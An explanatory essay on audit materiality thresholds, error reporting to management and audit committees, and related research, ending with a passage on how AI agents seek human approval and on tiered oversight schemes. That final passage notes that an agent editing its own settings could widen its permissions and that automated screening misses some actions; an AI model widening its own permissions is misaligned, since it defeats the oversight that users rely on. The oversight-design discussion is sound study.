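The PCAOB treats such convenient discoveries as a possible sign of management bias. Auditors have to find out why nobody noticed the errors earlier, consider the implications for management's integrity, and do more work on the risk of further undetected errors. They should also be suspicious if management corrects errors that understate profit but leaves those that overstate it.

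The warranty figure is also an estimate. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, urges particular care when offsetting an error in an estimate against an error that can be measured precisely. The £0.90m valuation error is certain because the company knows what it paid for its stock, but the £1m may turn out not to exist, since nobody yet knows how many products will need repairs.

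An error that is material on its own generally cannot be offset by another error. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by £20m, its profit is correct, but anyone looking at its sales is misled. The FRC and the SEC staff both say that if the revenue overstatement is material, the accounts as a whole are materially wrong.

### Small errors that matter

The SEC staff wrote their 1999 bulletin because some companies and auditors were treating 5% as a safe harbour. In the bulletin's example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4%, and management and the auditor conclude that this is acceptable because no item is misstated by more than 5%. The staff did not object to 5% as a starting point, but said that relying on it alone had no basis in accounting literature or law.

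The bulletin, ISA 450 and AS 2810 all list circumstances that can make a small error material. Many involve a threshold that the company has barely met, such as the loan terms and bonus targets mentioned earlier. An error might also turn a loss into a profit or hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. Suppose the £100m company reports a profit of exactly £100m, and its directors receive a bonus if profit reaches that figure. They would lose the bonus if the missing £60,000 payment were recorded, or even if a £5,000 overstatement of profit were corrected. An auditor therefore can't discard every error below £250,000 without looking at it.

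Other circumstances concern what the error could lead to. The PCAOB's example is a small illegal payment that could expose the company to a large liability or cost it a lot of revenue. The FRC lists an accounting policy that has little effect this year but is likely to have a material effect later.

Auditors also consider whether an error was deliberate. The SEC staff reasoned that managers who deliberately misstate earnings by a small amount presumably think it will matter to investors. A manager who knows the auditor's percentage threshold could overstate profit by slightly less than that every year, and the staff thought investors would generally want to know. The PCAOB adds that a small misstatement involving senior management may point to a wider problem with their integrity, and auditors must then reassess the risk of fraud. The UK strengthened its own rules on fraud in March 2026,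 according to The Accountant's *FRC issues final UK audit standard revisions on fraud and going concern* (2026).

The FRC says that these circumstances do not necessarily make an error material, so the auditor still has to judge how much each one matters to users of the accounts.

Judgement can also work in the company's favour. The FRC accepts that an item on the wrong line of the balance sheet may not matter even if it exceeds materiality, for instance if it is small compared with the lines involved and does not affect profit or any key ratio. But companies have an incentive to overuse this argument. In 2022 conference materials from PLI, a US legal education provider, SEC accounting staff reported that they often heard companies argue that a large error was immaterial for qualitative reasons, and said companies needed to be more objective about this.

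### Errors that carry into later years

An error that management leaves uncorrected because it is immaterial carries over into the next year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records $20 too much expense every year for five years. By the fifth year, a liability on its balance sheet is $100 too high.

Auditors and companies commonly measured this error in two ways. The "rollover" method counts only the part that arose in this year's income statement, which is $20. The "iron curtain" method counts the total error in the year-end balance sheet, which is $100.

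A company that uses only the rollover method can dismiss $20 every year while the error on its balance sheet grows. Eventually the error may be so large that correcting it would distort a single year's profit. Removing the full $100 in the fifth year would cut that year's expenses by $100, although only $20 of the error belongs to that year, so profit would be $80 too high. The SEC staff knew of companies that had let errors grow until the correction itself would be material, and had then concluded that the errors should stay on the balance sheet permanently.

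The iron curtain method counts the $100 but not the $80 distortion, because it treats correcting old errors as proper accounting. The SEC staff therefore want companies to measure errors both ways, and to adjust the accounts if either result is material. If the $80 distortion would be material, the company should correct the earlier years' figures instead.

The £0.40m cut-off error shows why both measures are useful. If management leaves it uncorrected, next year's accounts will be missing £0.40m of sales already booked this year. If the company makes the same mistake at the end of next year, those accounts will also include £0.40m of sales that belong to the year after. The two errors will cancel out, so next year's profit will be right and the rollover method will show no error, but the balance sheet will still overstate what customers owe by £0.40m.

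UK auditors have more freedom. The FRC accepts several ways of evaluating errors from earlier years, and notes that using the same one each time gives consistency. It also points out that correcting every misstatement, however small, prevents this build-up.

*Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors responded negatively when US companies disclosed, under the 2006 bulletin, errors that auditors had once let through. The response was associated with whether the current auditor had waived the error and with how important the client was. Investors may therefore have been reacting to doubts about the auditor's independence as well as to the amounts.

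## Who is told what, and when?

An error on the schedule of misstatements may be reported to management, the audit committee or the people who read the published accounts. Once an error is above the clearly trivial threshold, who is told depends mostly on whether management corrects it and what kind of error it is.

### Telling management

Suppose the auditor of the £100m company finds that its stock is overvalued by £0.90m, one of the five errors on the worked schedule. Under ISA 450, the FRC requires auditors to tell management promptly about every misstatement they accumulate and ask management to correct them all. The request is the same for an error of £300,000 as for one of £3m. The auditor ordinarily tells someone with the responsibility and authority to evaluate the error and act on it. For a stock valuation, that is probably the finance director rather than the warehouse manager.

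Telling management early gives it time to check whether the auditor is right. If management refuses to correct an error, the auditor has to find out why and consider the reasons when judging whether the accounts are materially wrong. The reason may be innocent, such as an imprecise projection, or it may suggest bias.

Auditors also ask management to state in writing whether it believes the uncorrected errors are immaterial, individually and in aggregate, with a summary of the errors attached. Managers who do not accept that an item is an error can write that they disagree and explain why. The auditor still has to reach an independent conclusion.

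### Telling the audit committee

If management leaves the £0.90m uncorrected, the auditor must tell the audit committee, explain how the uncorrected errors could affect the audit opinion, and ask again for a correction. The committee oversees the finance director, so the second request may succeed where the first failed.

The auditor has to identify each material uncorrected error individually. When there are many immaterial ones, the FRC allows the auditor to give only their number and total effect. If management had declined to correct 12 errors of about £275,000 each, the auditor could tell the committee that 12 errors together overstate profit by £3.3m. The committee can compare that total with the £5m limit without reading 12 descriptions. But the total doesn't show whether ten of the errors came from the same warehouse, so an auditor who notices such a pattern should describe it.

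American audit committees get more detail. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1301*, auditors must give the committee the same schedule of uncorrected misstatements they gave management. They must also discuss why the errors are immaterial, or make sure management has adequately done so. Auditors have to warn the committee if the errors, or whatever caused them, could make future accounts materially wrong, even if the errors are immaterial this year.

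The committee may also hear about amounts that are not on the schedule. If management's estimates are each reasonable but together suggest bias, the PCAOB requires the auditor to tell the committee.

Management may tell the committee about a problem before the auditor does. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 260 (Revised)*, the South African regulator's copy of the international standard on communicating with boards, still requires the auditor to report the problem, although management's report may change the form or timing of the auditor's. The standard also suggests that the committee meet the auditor at least once a year without management present. Otherwise, the committee might hear only management's account of its own mistakes.

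In a small company, the same people may manage the business and oversee its accounts, and the auditor need not tell them everything twice. The auditor must still be satisfied that everyone with an oversight role is adequately informed. The IRBA text gives the example of a marketing director who does not know what the auditor discussed with the director responsible for the accounts.

### Errors that management corrects

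If management corrects the £0.90m error, British and American rules differ on what the committee hears about it.

The PCAOB requires auditors to tell the committee about corrected errors that are not clearly trivial and that might not have been detected without the audit. The auditors must also discuss with the committee what these errors imply for the company's financial reporting process. An error that the company's month-end checks would have caught is evidence that those checks work. If only the auditor would have caught the £0.90m, similar errors may be getting into the figures the company produces between audits.

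The FRC says in non-binding guidance that telling the committee about *material* errors that management has corrected "may assist" its members in their work, including their review of the company's controls. It does not mention smaller corrections. The £0.90m stock error is well below overall materiality, so a British committee might never hear of it.

Suppose the auditor finds £4m of errors every year and management always corrects all of them. The American committee would hear about any the company might have missed. The British committee could receive an empty list of uncorrected errors each year, even though the finance department depends on the auditor to get the accounts right. The auditor might still report the pattern, because ISA 260 requires auditors to tell the committee about significant matters discussed with management. But the auditor would first have to judge the pattern significant,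 whereas the American rule applies to each error.

The American rule seems better for a committee that wants to know how reliable the company's records are. The British approach makes more sense if the committee only cares whether the final accounts are right, because a corrected error no longer affects them.

### When the audit opinion changes

Investors usually hear nothing about individual errors. If management corrects a £6m error before the company publishes its accounts, the error gives the auditor no reason to change the audit opinion.

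If the accounts remain materially wrong, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a specified problem, or an adverse opinion, which rejects them as a whole. If the auditor has not found a material error but cannot get enough evidence to rule one out, the PCAOB standards call for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion.

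Suppose the £100m company's management corrects the three factual errors on the worked schedule and leaves the other two. The auditor tells the committee about the remaining £2.90m. Investors see an unqualified opinion if nothing else makes those errors material and the auditor has enough evidence about the rest of the accounts.

### Performance materiality is not a reporting threshold

These rules apply equally to errors above and below performance materiality. Suppose the company has an error of £3.5m and another company of the same size has one of £4m. Both companies have performance materiality of £3.75m and overall materiality of £5m, which neither error reaches on its own. Each auditor tells management about the error, asks for a correction, and tells the audit committee if management refuses.

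ISA 450 mentions performance materiality only in connection with the auditor's own work. Some firms require technical consultations when errors come near that amount, but these also take place inside the audit firm.

The reporting amount can be far smaller than the planning amount. In the audit of NCC Group, the cyber security company, the threshold for reporting errors to the audit committee was £150,000, one-fifteenth of performance materiality. The auditors would report an error of £160,000 to the committee even though it is far too small to be material by size.

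Auditors set three amounts, but only two directly affect what they report. The clearly trivial threshold normally determines whether they must tell anyone outside the audit team about an error. Overall materiality helps determine whether they must identify an uncorrected error individually to the committee, and whether their opinion changes. Performance materiality affects reporting indirectly, because it influences how closely auditors test, and closer testing finds more errors to report.

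### Fraud

Some matters go to the committee because of their nature, however small the amount. Of these, fraud has the most detailed rules.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) contains the new international rules on fraud, which apply to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, the UK edition takes effect on the same date, and a 2021 edition applies until then.

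Under the new rules, auditors must tell an appropriate level of management about any fraud they identify or suspect, unless the law forbids it. When they ask about it, they should ordinarily ask someone at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. They must tell the audit committee if the fraud involves management or employees with significant roles in the company's controls. If it involves anyone else, they must tell the committee unless the matter is "clearly inconsequential".

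Suppose a warehouse worker steals £200 of stock, and the finance director invents a business trip to claim £200 in expenses. The auditor tells management about the warehouse worker, but can probably treat the theft as clearly inconsequential and leave it out of the report to the committee. The auditor has to tell the committee about the finance director, because that exemption doesn't cover fraud by management.

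The finance director also supplies much of the auditor's evidence. If the director lied about a trip, the auditor has reason to doubt the director's explanations of the stock valuation and the allowance for customers who will not pay. When auditors suspect management, they must also discuss with the committee what further work they need to do to finish the audit. In one example in ISA 240 (Revised), the auditor doubts management's integrity so seriously that all work on the audit stops until the matter is resolved.

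The auditor and the committee can agree early in the audit that the auditor will also report minor frauds by other employees. Some committees may want this, for instance if they are worried about theft at a particular site.

### What "clearly inconsequential" means

ISA 450 uses "clearly inconsequential" in its test for whether a misstatement is clearly trivial, and auditors can set an amount to help them apply that test. In the fraud rules, the phrase describes a person's conduct and its possible consequences, and there is no equivalent amount.

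The auditor also has to investigate before using the exemption. For any fraud or suspected fraud, ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to question management and to evaluate the company's own investigation and remedies, if there are any, before deciding that the matter is clearly inconsequential. An auditor who dismissed a £200 theft because £200 is less than £250,000 would not learn whether it was one of hundreds or whether the worker's manager had known about it.

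The rules on breaking the law use the same phrase. The UK edition in force, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 250 Section A*, dates from 2019, and the FRC consulted on a replacement in 2026. Under the replacement, *Proposed ISA (UK) 250* (2026), auditors would have to tell the audit committee about any breach of law or regulation they become aware of, unless it is clearly inconsequential. If they believe a breach is intentional and material, they would have to do so as soon as practicable.

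If a sales manager paid a £20,000 bribe to win an export licence, the auditor could not treat it as clearly inconsequential, even though the amount is less than a tenth of the clearly trivial threshold.

If the auditor suspects management is involved, the draft requires the auditor to report to the next higher authority in the company, such as the audit committee. If there is no higher authority, or the auditor thinks nobody will act on the report, the auditor must consider getting legal advice. Auditors may also have to report some matters to a regulator or another authority outside the company.

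Occasionally, the law may forbid an auditor from telling the company about a problem. For example, if an auditor has to report suspected money laundering to the authorities, telling the company could alert the suspects. An auditor who followed only the usual routing rules could damage the investigation.

### Disagreements and obstruction

American auditors must tell the audit committee about any disagreement with management, resolved or not, that could be significant to the accounts or the audit report. If management wanted to book £6m of sales early and gave way after two weeks of argument, there would be no error to put on the schedule, but the committee would still learn what management had tried to do. The PCAOB exempts differences of opinion that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest.

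Auditors also have to report significant difficulties in doing the audit, such as long delays, unreasonable restrictions, or managers who will not provide information. These difficulties have no amount to compare with a threshold. For example, if management refuses to let the auditor see the contracts with its largest customer, the auditor may have found no errors in those sales only because nobody could check them. The committee needs to know this before it treats a short list of errors as reassuring.

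### Weaknesses in controls

Auditors grade weaknesses in a company's controls separately from errors in its accounts. AS 1301 refers them to two other PCAOB standards, AS 1305 and AS 2201, which use three grades:

- A deficiency exists when a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis.
- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting.
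- A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement on a timely basis.

American auditors report material weaknesses and significant deficiencies in writing to both management and the audit committee. When they audit the controls as well as the accounts, they also give management a written list of the lesser deficiencies and tell the committee that they have done so. The committee can then ask for the list. A material weakness also leads to an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the opinion on the accounts is unqualified.

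The international standard, ISA 265, has only two grades, deficiency and significant deficiency. Auditors report significant deficiencies in writing to those charged with governance and to management. They tell management about other deficiencies if these are important enough to merit its attention.

These grades depend on the errors a weakness could allow, which may be much larger than any it has caused. For instance, the warehouse software that records sales too early may have caused an error of only £0.40m this year, or 8% of overall materiality. But if the software handles most of the company's sales, it could easily cause an error of more than £5m next year, and American auditors might call it a material weakness.

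A control weakness can be significant even if the auditor has found no misstatement. ISA 240 (Revised) lists the lack of a process for investigating suspected fraud as one indicator of a significant deficiency. Another is management fraud that the company's controls failed to prevent, whether or not the amount was material.

Reporting on controls also partly closes the gap in the British rules on corrected errors. If management corrects the £0.40m error, the committee may never hear about it. But the software will still be wrong, and the auditor must tell the committee about that if they judge it to be a significant deficiency.

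### Timing and form

The standards mostly require auditors to communicate on a "timely" basis and set no deadlines in days. The PCAOB requires them to tell the committee everything on its list before issuing their report. Within that limit, the timing depends on how significant the matter is and how much follow-up it needs. If the whole committee cannot meet soon enough, the auditor may tell the chair first and the other members later. For fraud, the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a new general requirement to communicate at appropriate times throughout the audit.

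Auditors can report many matters orally, but ISA 260 requires them to put significant findings in writing if an oral report to the committee would not be adequate. They must record what they reported orally, when, and to whom.

| Matter | Who hears | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly trivial error | Nobody has to | No set time | None |
| Any accumulated misstatement | Management | Promptly, during the audit | Oral or written, with a request to correct it |
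| Uncorrected misstatement | Audit committee | In time to act, and in the US before the audit report | UK: material errors individually, many immaterial ones as a number and total. US: the schedule given to management |
| Corrected misstatement, US | Audit committee, if it is not clearly trivial and the company might have missed it | Before the audit report | Oral or written |
| Corrected misstatement, UK | Audit committee, at the auditor's discretion if the error was material | No set time | No set form |
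| Accounts still materially wrong | Readers of the accounts | When the audit report comes out | Qualified or adverse opinion |
| Fraud involving management or key control staff | An appropriate level of management, and the audit committee | Promptly | Oral or written; writing may be necessary for senior management |
| Clearly inconsequential fraud by anyone else | Management, and the audit committee if it has agreed to hear | As soon as practicable | Oral or written |
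| Breach of law that is not clearly inconsequential (UK draft) | Audit committee, or the next higher authority if it involves management | As soon as practicable if intentional and material | No set form |
| Significant disagreement or obstruction, US | Audit committee | Before the audit report | Oral or written |
| Significant deficiency or material weakness in controls | Management and audit committee | Promptly, and in the US before the audit report | Written |
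| Lesser control deficiency | Management | During or soon after the audit | Written in US audits of controls, otherwise often oral |

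## Do the tiers work in audits?

The best test would give some auditors three thresholds and others only one, then count the errors left in the published accounts. None of the studies discussed here does that. Auditing standards require several thresholds in every audit, so researchers have no ordinary audits with a single threshold to compare against.

Researchers could get a rough idea of whether several thresholds are better than one by counting the audits in which no single error on the schedule exceeded overall materiality but the errors together did. An auditor who compared each error only with a single threshold would have missed the problem in those audits. Existing studies bear on the question only indirectly, because they mostly examine where auditors set their thresholds and what people do about the errors above them.

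### Do looser thresholds let more errors through?

Overall materiality is hard to study in the US because outsiders rarely see the figure. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, avoided this problem by using documents that the eight largest audit firms had given to PCAOB inspectors. Their sample covers 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015.

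Materiality of $5m might be strict for one company and lax for another, so the researchers worked out where each amount fell within the company's normal range. If that range ran from $3m to $10m, for example, $4m would be strict and $9m would be lax.

Auditors who set looser materiality thresholds worked fewer hours, charged lower fees, and proposed corrections that added up to less. In extreme cases, their clients were more likely to restate their accounts, which means publishing corrected versions of figures the auditor had already approved.

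The results on hours and fees are expected, since a higher threshold is supposed to mean less testing. The smaller corrections could mean that auditors missed errors, or that they chose higher thresholds for companies with good records, which had fewer errors to find. The restatements are evidence against the second explanation, at least in the extreme cases, because companies with good records should not restate more often.

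But the researchers could not assign thresholds at random. A team under pressure to keep its fee down might choose a loose threshold and also do careless work unrelated to the threshold, which would make loose thresholds look more harmful than they are. Auditors might also choose tight thresholds for companies they distrust. If those companies restate more often anyway, loose thresholds would look less harmful than they are.

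Restatements are also an imperfect measure because they reveal only the errors that someone found. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* describes a further problem in research on audit fees. Misstatements generally persist until someone detects them, at which point the misstatement rate drops sharply and the audit fee rises. The two therefore appear to be linked even if neither caused the other. Materiality thresholds could produce the same misleading correlation, because an auditor who discovers an old error might tighten materiality in the year the company corrects it.

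The results may also apply less well to other audits, since PCAOB inspectors choose the audits they think are most likely to be deficient. Choudhary and colleagues checked for bias from this selection and were fairly reassured, but could not rule it out.

Their study measures only overall materiality. The two lower thresholds are usually percentages of it, so a high overall figure tends to raise them too. Errors may have got through because the auditor tested too little, discarded too many small errors or accepted too large a total. The link with restatements is a reason to worry about high thresholds, but auditors can't tell from it which one to lower.

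### What happens to the errors auditors find

Audits do turn up large errors. *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution* (Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey of 462 audit partners and interviews with 24 partners, finance chiefs and audit committee members. Partners identified material misstatements in about 9% of audits of public companies and 15% of audits of private ones. They considered loan terms and doubts about a company's survival bigger risk factors than pressure to meet an earnings target.

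These are the partners' own accounts of their work, so they leave out whatever the partners missed. The partners also said they sometimes use qualitative factors to waive an error that seems material, which means letting management leave it uncorrected.

*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, examines which proposed corrections companies make and which they avoid, again using audits the PCAOB had inspected. An article by the IMA, an American association of management accountants, describes what seems to be an earlier version of the study, which used data on 1,681 companies.

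The researchers found that waived corrections were associated with more material misstatements and with incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. The waivers may not have caused the misstatements, since a company with poor records gives its auditor more errors to waive. But the link with earnings targets is a bad sign, because errors that help a company meet a forecast are among the small ones the SEC staff warned about in 1999, and management has the most reason to leave them uncorrected.

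The study also gives some support for keeping a list of waived errors. In the year after a waiver, auditors did more work, charged more and proposed larger corrections. The researchers think this is consistent with auditors responding to the extra risk. If so, the waived errors were still useful as a warning. An auditor who ignored everything below a single threshold would have no record of them.

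*Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2012) found that auditors were less likely to let material errors stand when audit fees were higher or when audit committees had more financial expertise. Higher fees might pay for more work, or they might be more common at companies that auditors watch closely.

An audit committee can have its own reasons to leave an error uncorrected. *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (2015) links short-term stock options for committee members to waiving corrections that would have made the company miss analysts' forecasts. A member with such options could lose money by insisting on a correction. Reporting an error to someone more senior is a weaker safeguard if that person also benefits from leaving it alone.

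Auditors also consider whether errors cancel out when deciding which to waive. Ruhnke and Schmidt (2019), in *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements*, analysed a large sample of corrections from one of the four largest audit firms in Germany and found that offsetting effects on income played a key part in these decisions. Managers can exploit this. At Waste Management, an American rubbish collection company, executives secretly used one-off gains to offset about $490m of unrelated expenses and old misstatements. The SEC sanctioned the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for allowing it.

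### A test of the middle threshold

Auditors disagree about what to do with an error that is above performance materiality but below overall materiality. Suppose the £100m company has overstated its stock by £4m. Some argue that the accounts as a whole are fine, because £4m is less than the £5m limit. Others argue that the stock figure is materially wrong by the standard the auditor used to test it, which makes the accounts wrong too. The auditor has to ask for a correction either way, but the standards are unclear on whether the auditor should insist.

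*Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018) reports an experiment on this situation. In it, 143 experienced German auditors read a case about a company with two errors in opposite directions. Both errors were in fair value estimates, so the amounts were open to argument. For some auditors the errors were in the same account, and for others they were in different accounts. Some also faced pressure from management, which stood to lose a bonus. For those under pressure, the researchers varied whether the net error was above or below performance materiality.

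Most of the auditors corrected errors that fell between the two amounts. Auditors under pressure were most likely to deny management its bonus when the net error was above performance materiality and the errors were in different accounts. So performance materiality, which the standards intend for planning, also seems to affect how firmly auditors insist on a correction.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a middle tier. But every auditor in the experiment already worked with several thresholds, and none received a version of the case with only one threshold. The auditors also didn't risk losing a real client.

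The most experienced auditors were more likely than others to correct both errors in full when they were not under pressure, but more likely to waive both when they were. Experience may help an auditor find a respectable argument for whatever the client wants, particularly when the amounts are estimates.

A small error should sometimes count as more serious because of its nature. But according to earlier research that Messier and Schmidt cite, auditors are more likely to consider qualitative factors when they make an error less important than when they make it more important. Letting an error's nature override its size can therefore become an excuse for downgrading errors, unless the rule only allows moves to a higher tier.

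Management can even use small errors to bargain with the auditor. In another experiment they cite, by Hatfield and colleagues, the client began by agreeing to correct a clear-cut but immaterial error. This influenced the negotiation over a larger, more debatable error, and the researchers argued that the concession had put pressure on the auditor to concede something in return. A long list of small errors gives management many such concessions to offer.

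### Do the reports arrive?

American auditors have to tell the audit committee about corrected errors that the company might have missed. Auditors of smaller public companies often break this rule, though it looked better than the British one. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2024), a staff publication for these auditors, lists the schedule of corrected misstatements among the communications they most commonly fail to provide.

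Auditors also often failed to tell the committee about all the significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in the company's controls. And they often failed to make sure that it received a copy of management's letter giving its view of the uncorrected errors. A committee that got none of these documents could easily believe that the company kept accurate records, even if the auditor had spent weeks correcting them.

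The PCAOB staff mention a large number of deficiencies but give no rate, so readers cannot tell how many committees are missing information. Some firms have responded with templates for each stage of the audit. The staff think these work best when auditors must complete them and the partner in charge reviews them.

In its 2017 review, the FRC found that auditors had not told three UK audit committees the materiality figure, either at the planning stage or before giving their opinion. If an auditor told one of these committees that the uncorrected errors totalled £2.90m, its members couldn't tell whether that was close to the limit set by overall materiality or far below it.

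General inspection results don't help much in judging whether auditors have become better at reporting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) examines a sharp fall in serious deficiencies at the four largest firms between 2024 and 2025, and puts the odds of it being random at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have changed their methods or become more lenient. These deficiencies also concern whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion, so an auditor could avoid them and still fail to send the committee the schedule.

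### What audit committees and investors do with the information

The FRC asked 36 audit committee chairs about overall materiality, and 25 of them (69%) were content with the level their auditor had set. Another six (17%) had not discussed it or had no strong view. The rest either thought it was too high or had not been told what it was.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the 69%. Only four of the 25 satisfied chairs had compared the materiality figure with those in competitors' audit reports. The others may have had good reasons to be content, or they may have accepted whatever the auditor proposed. The chairs were also talking to the regulator, the FRC, and might not have wanted to admit that their committees had accepted a bad threshold. Few chairs had looked beyond the overall figure, and only 17% had discussed component materiality with their auditor.

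Trust in auditors may be part of the reason. *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that audit committee members generally believe audit quality is very high, while US senators and the chair of the PCAOB had been complaining about inspection deficiency rates of 46%. Both sides could be right, because a deficiency does not mean that the accounts are wrong. But a committee that confident in its auditor is less likely to question a materiality threshold.

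Committees seemed to get more use out of the errors themselves. The FRC was pleased to find committees using errors above the reporting threshold to understand the business and question management. One chair said the uncorrected errors were clear evidence that the auditor was challenging the company, and gave the committee a chance to find out how each error had arisen. These errors were too small to change the audit opinion, so the committee would probably never have heard of them if overall materiality had been the only threshold. This is perhaps the best evidence for a lower reporting threshold, though it comes from a few conversations and nobody measured whether the accounts improved.

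Investors gave a similar answer at the FRC's round table. Most said that investors did not understand materiality, and that many wrongly believed every firm calculated it the same way. They knew even less about performance materiality. But every investor there wanted to know more about the types of errors auditors had found, including those management had corrected, because this would show how aggressive the company's judgements were.

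### Are 5% and 75% just habits?

Auditors often use the same percentages, setting overall materiality at 5% of profit, performance materiality at 75% of that and a ceiling of 5% for the clearly trivial threshold. A research report from the AASB, which sets accounting standards in Australia, describes both auditors and the people who prepare accounts as applying materiality "largely in a mechanical fashion".

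The American data reflect better on auditors. Choudhary and colleagues found that 5% of pretax income was the most common materiality threshold, but many auditors used something else. Differences in companies' income, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in the thresholds' dollar amounts. That alone doesn't prove much, because income would have explained nearly all of the variation if every auditor had automatically applied 5%. Better evidence is that the weight auditors gave to each of the three figures changed with the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance, so although they may have started from a rule of thumb, many of them adjusted it.

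Auditors have good reasons to start from a common percentage. The four chairs who compared their materiality with competitors' could learn from the comparison only because auditors calculate materiality in roughly similar ways. Some chairs also told the FRC that they took comfort from a "standard" 5%. A convention makes an unusual choice easier to spot, and an auditor can cite it when management asks for a higher threshold.

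A shared default is also easy to change. After the FRC criticised high thresholds in 2013, four of the six firms it had reviewed introduced lower guidance for profit benchmarks. That would have affected many audits at once, but a bad default spreads just as quickly.

The 75% is more worrying than the 5%, which at least rises and falls with the company's profit. If auditors use 75% whether a company's controls are weak or strong, the margin no longer reflects how much error they expect. The large listed companies in the UK data may mostly have strong controls, so 75% could be right for most of them. To find out, researchers would need to compare the percentage used in each audit with the errors the auditor later found.

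The firms' own checks suggest that at least some of these choices were careless. Internal monitoring at seven of the eight firms in the 2017 review had found problems with materiality, including overall levels that were too high and unsuitable benchmarks. At three firms, the FRC found that audit teams had chosen the top of the permitted range without properly justifying it. Auditors are less likely to apply a default without thinking if they have to explain why it suits the company and get someone else's agreement before loosening it.

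## How do AI agents report to people now?

The simplest way for an AI agent to report to a person is to stop before it acts and ask for a yes or no. The café owner's agent could show her a £212 payment to the bakery and wait for her to approve or reject it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks before each action by default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

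### Variations on yes or no

The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) shows that products differ in how often the agent asks and what the person can answer. Some save an answer so the agent doesn't have to ask again about the same kind of action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person change an action's details before approving it, so the café owner could correct the amount of a payment. In Cursor, a programming tool, administrators can allow an action, attach a warning to it, require another check or block it.

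Devin, another programming agent, asks about a whole plan instead of each step. OpenAI's Codex runs freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace, and asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. This is close to a single threshold, except that it depends on where the agent acts rather than on an amount.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that also uses location. Its agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before changing a file elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a computing job. The developers settled on the rule about other files after trying the system, because an edit to the agent's own settings could widen its permissions. The rule is an override by nature, since it applies even if the edit is a single line long.

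People who get too many prompts can start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. It recommends fixed rules that block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave everything else to a person. An action that nobody thought to classify therefore goes to a person, much as auditors record an error if they have any doubt that it is trivial.

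Approval fatigue is hard to measure. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of agents' requests, a figure it attributes to Anthropic. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 95% of the requests were harmless, someone who read them all would approve about as many. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests users rejected.

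Anthropic has since given Claude Code an "auto mode", which screens actions automatically so users see fewer prompts. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

### Act, notify or ask

Newer schemes add a step between acting without telling anyone and stopping to ask. The agent takes minor actions and logs them, takes moderate ones and tells someone, and asks before taking serious ones.

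Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends this to customers who build agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them:

- **Autonomous:** the action is low-risk and reversible, so the agent goes ahead.
- **Notify:** the action is medium-risk, so the agent goes ahead and the operator knows about it.
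- **Approve:** the action is high-risk or irreversible, so the agent waits for a person to agree.

AWS does not define medium risk, so each customer has to decide what counts as medium. The café owner might put a routine bill in the notify tier and a payment to a bank account the agent has never used in the approve tier. Another owner could reasonably choose differently. AWS also doesn't specify whether notices should arrive one by one or in a digest.

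Taken literally, the rule on irreversible actions would also produce a lot of approval prompts. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an agent that answers customers' emails about opening hours would need approval for every reply, however harmless.

AWS tells customers to write the tiers as rules in separate software, so the agent does not choose the tier. The software checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Another automatic filter removes anything that breaks the customer's policies, so reviewers should see only the ambiguous cases. Each request to a reviewer should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should fall back on a safe default.

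Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a more useful middle tier. The agent approves minor actions itself and logs them, and it needs a person's approval for serious ones. For actions in between, it announces what it is about to do and gives the person a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel.

An agent that goes ahead unless someone objects within thirty seconds treats silence as consent, whereas AWS wants a backup reviewer or a safe default when nobody answers a request for approval. If the café owner is serving customers when the message arrives, the thirty seconds will pass before she looks at her phone, and the agent will pay the bill. A longer window would help her but slow the agent down.

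Roitman allows the user to set the thresholds or the system to learn them. Learned thresholds could save the user some work, but they work well only if she pays attention to what she approves. If she approves payments by reflex, the system might infer that she accepts larger ones and stop requesting approval for them.

### Graduated oversight in regulated fields

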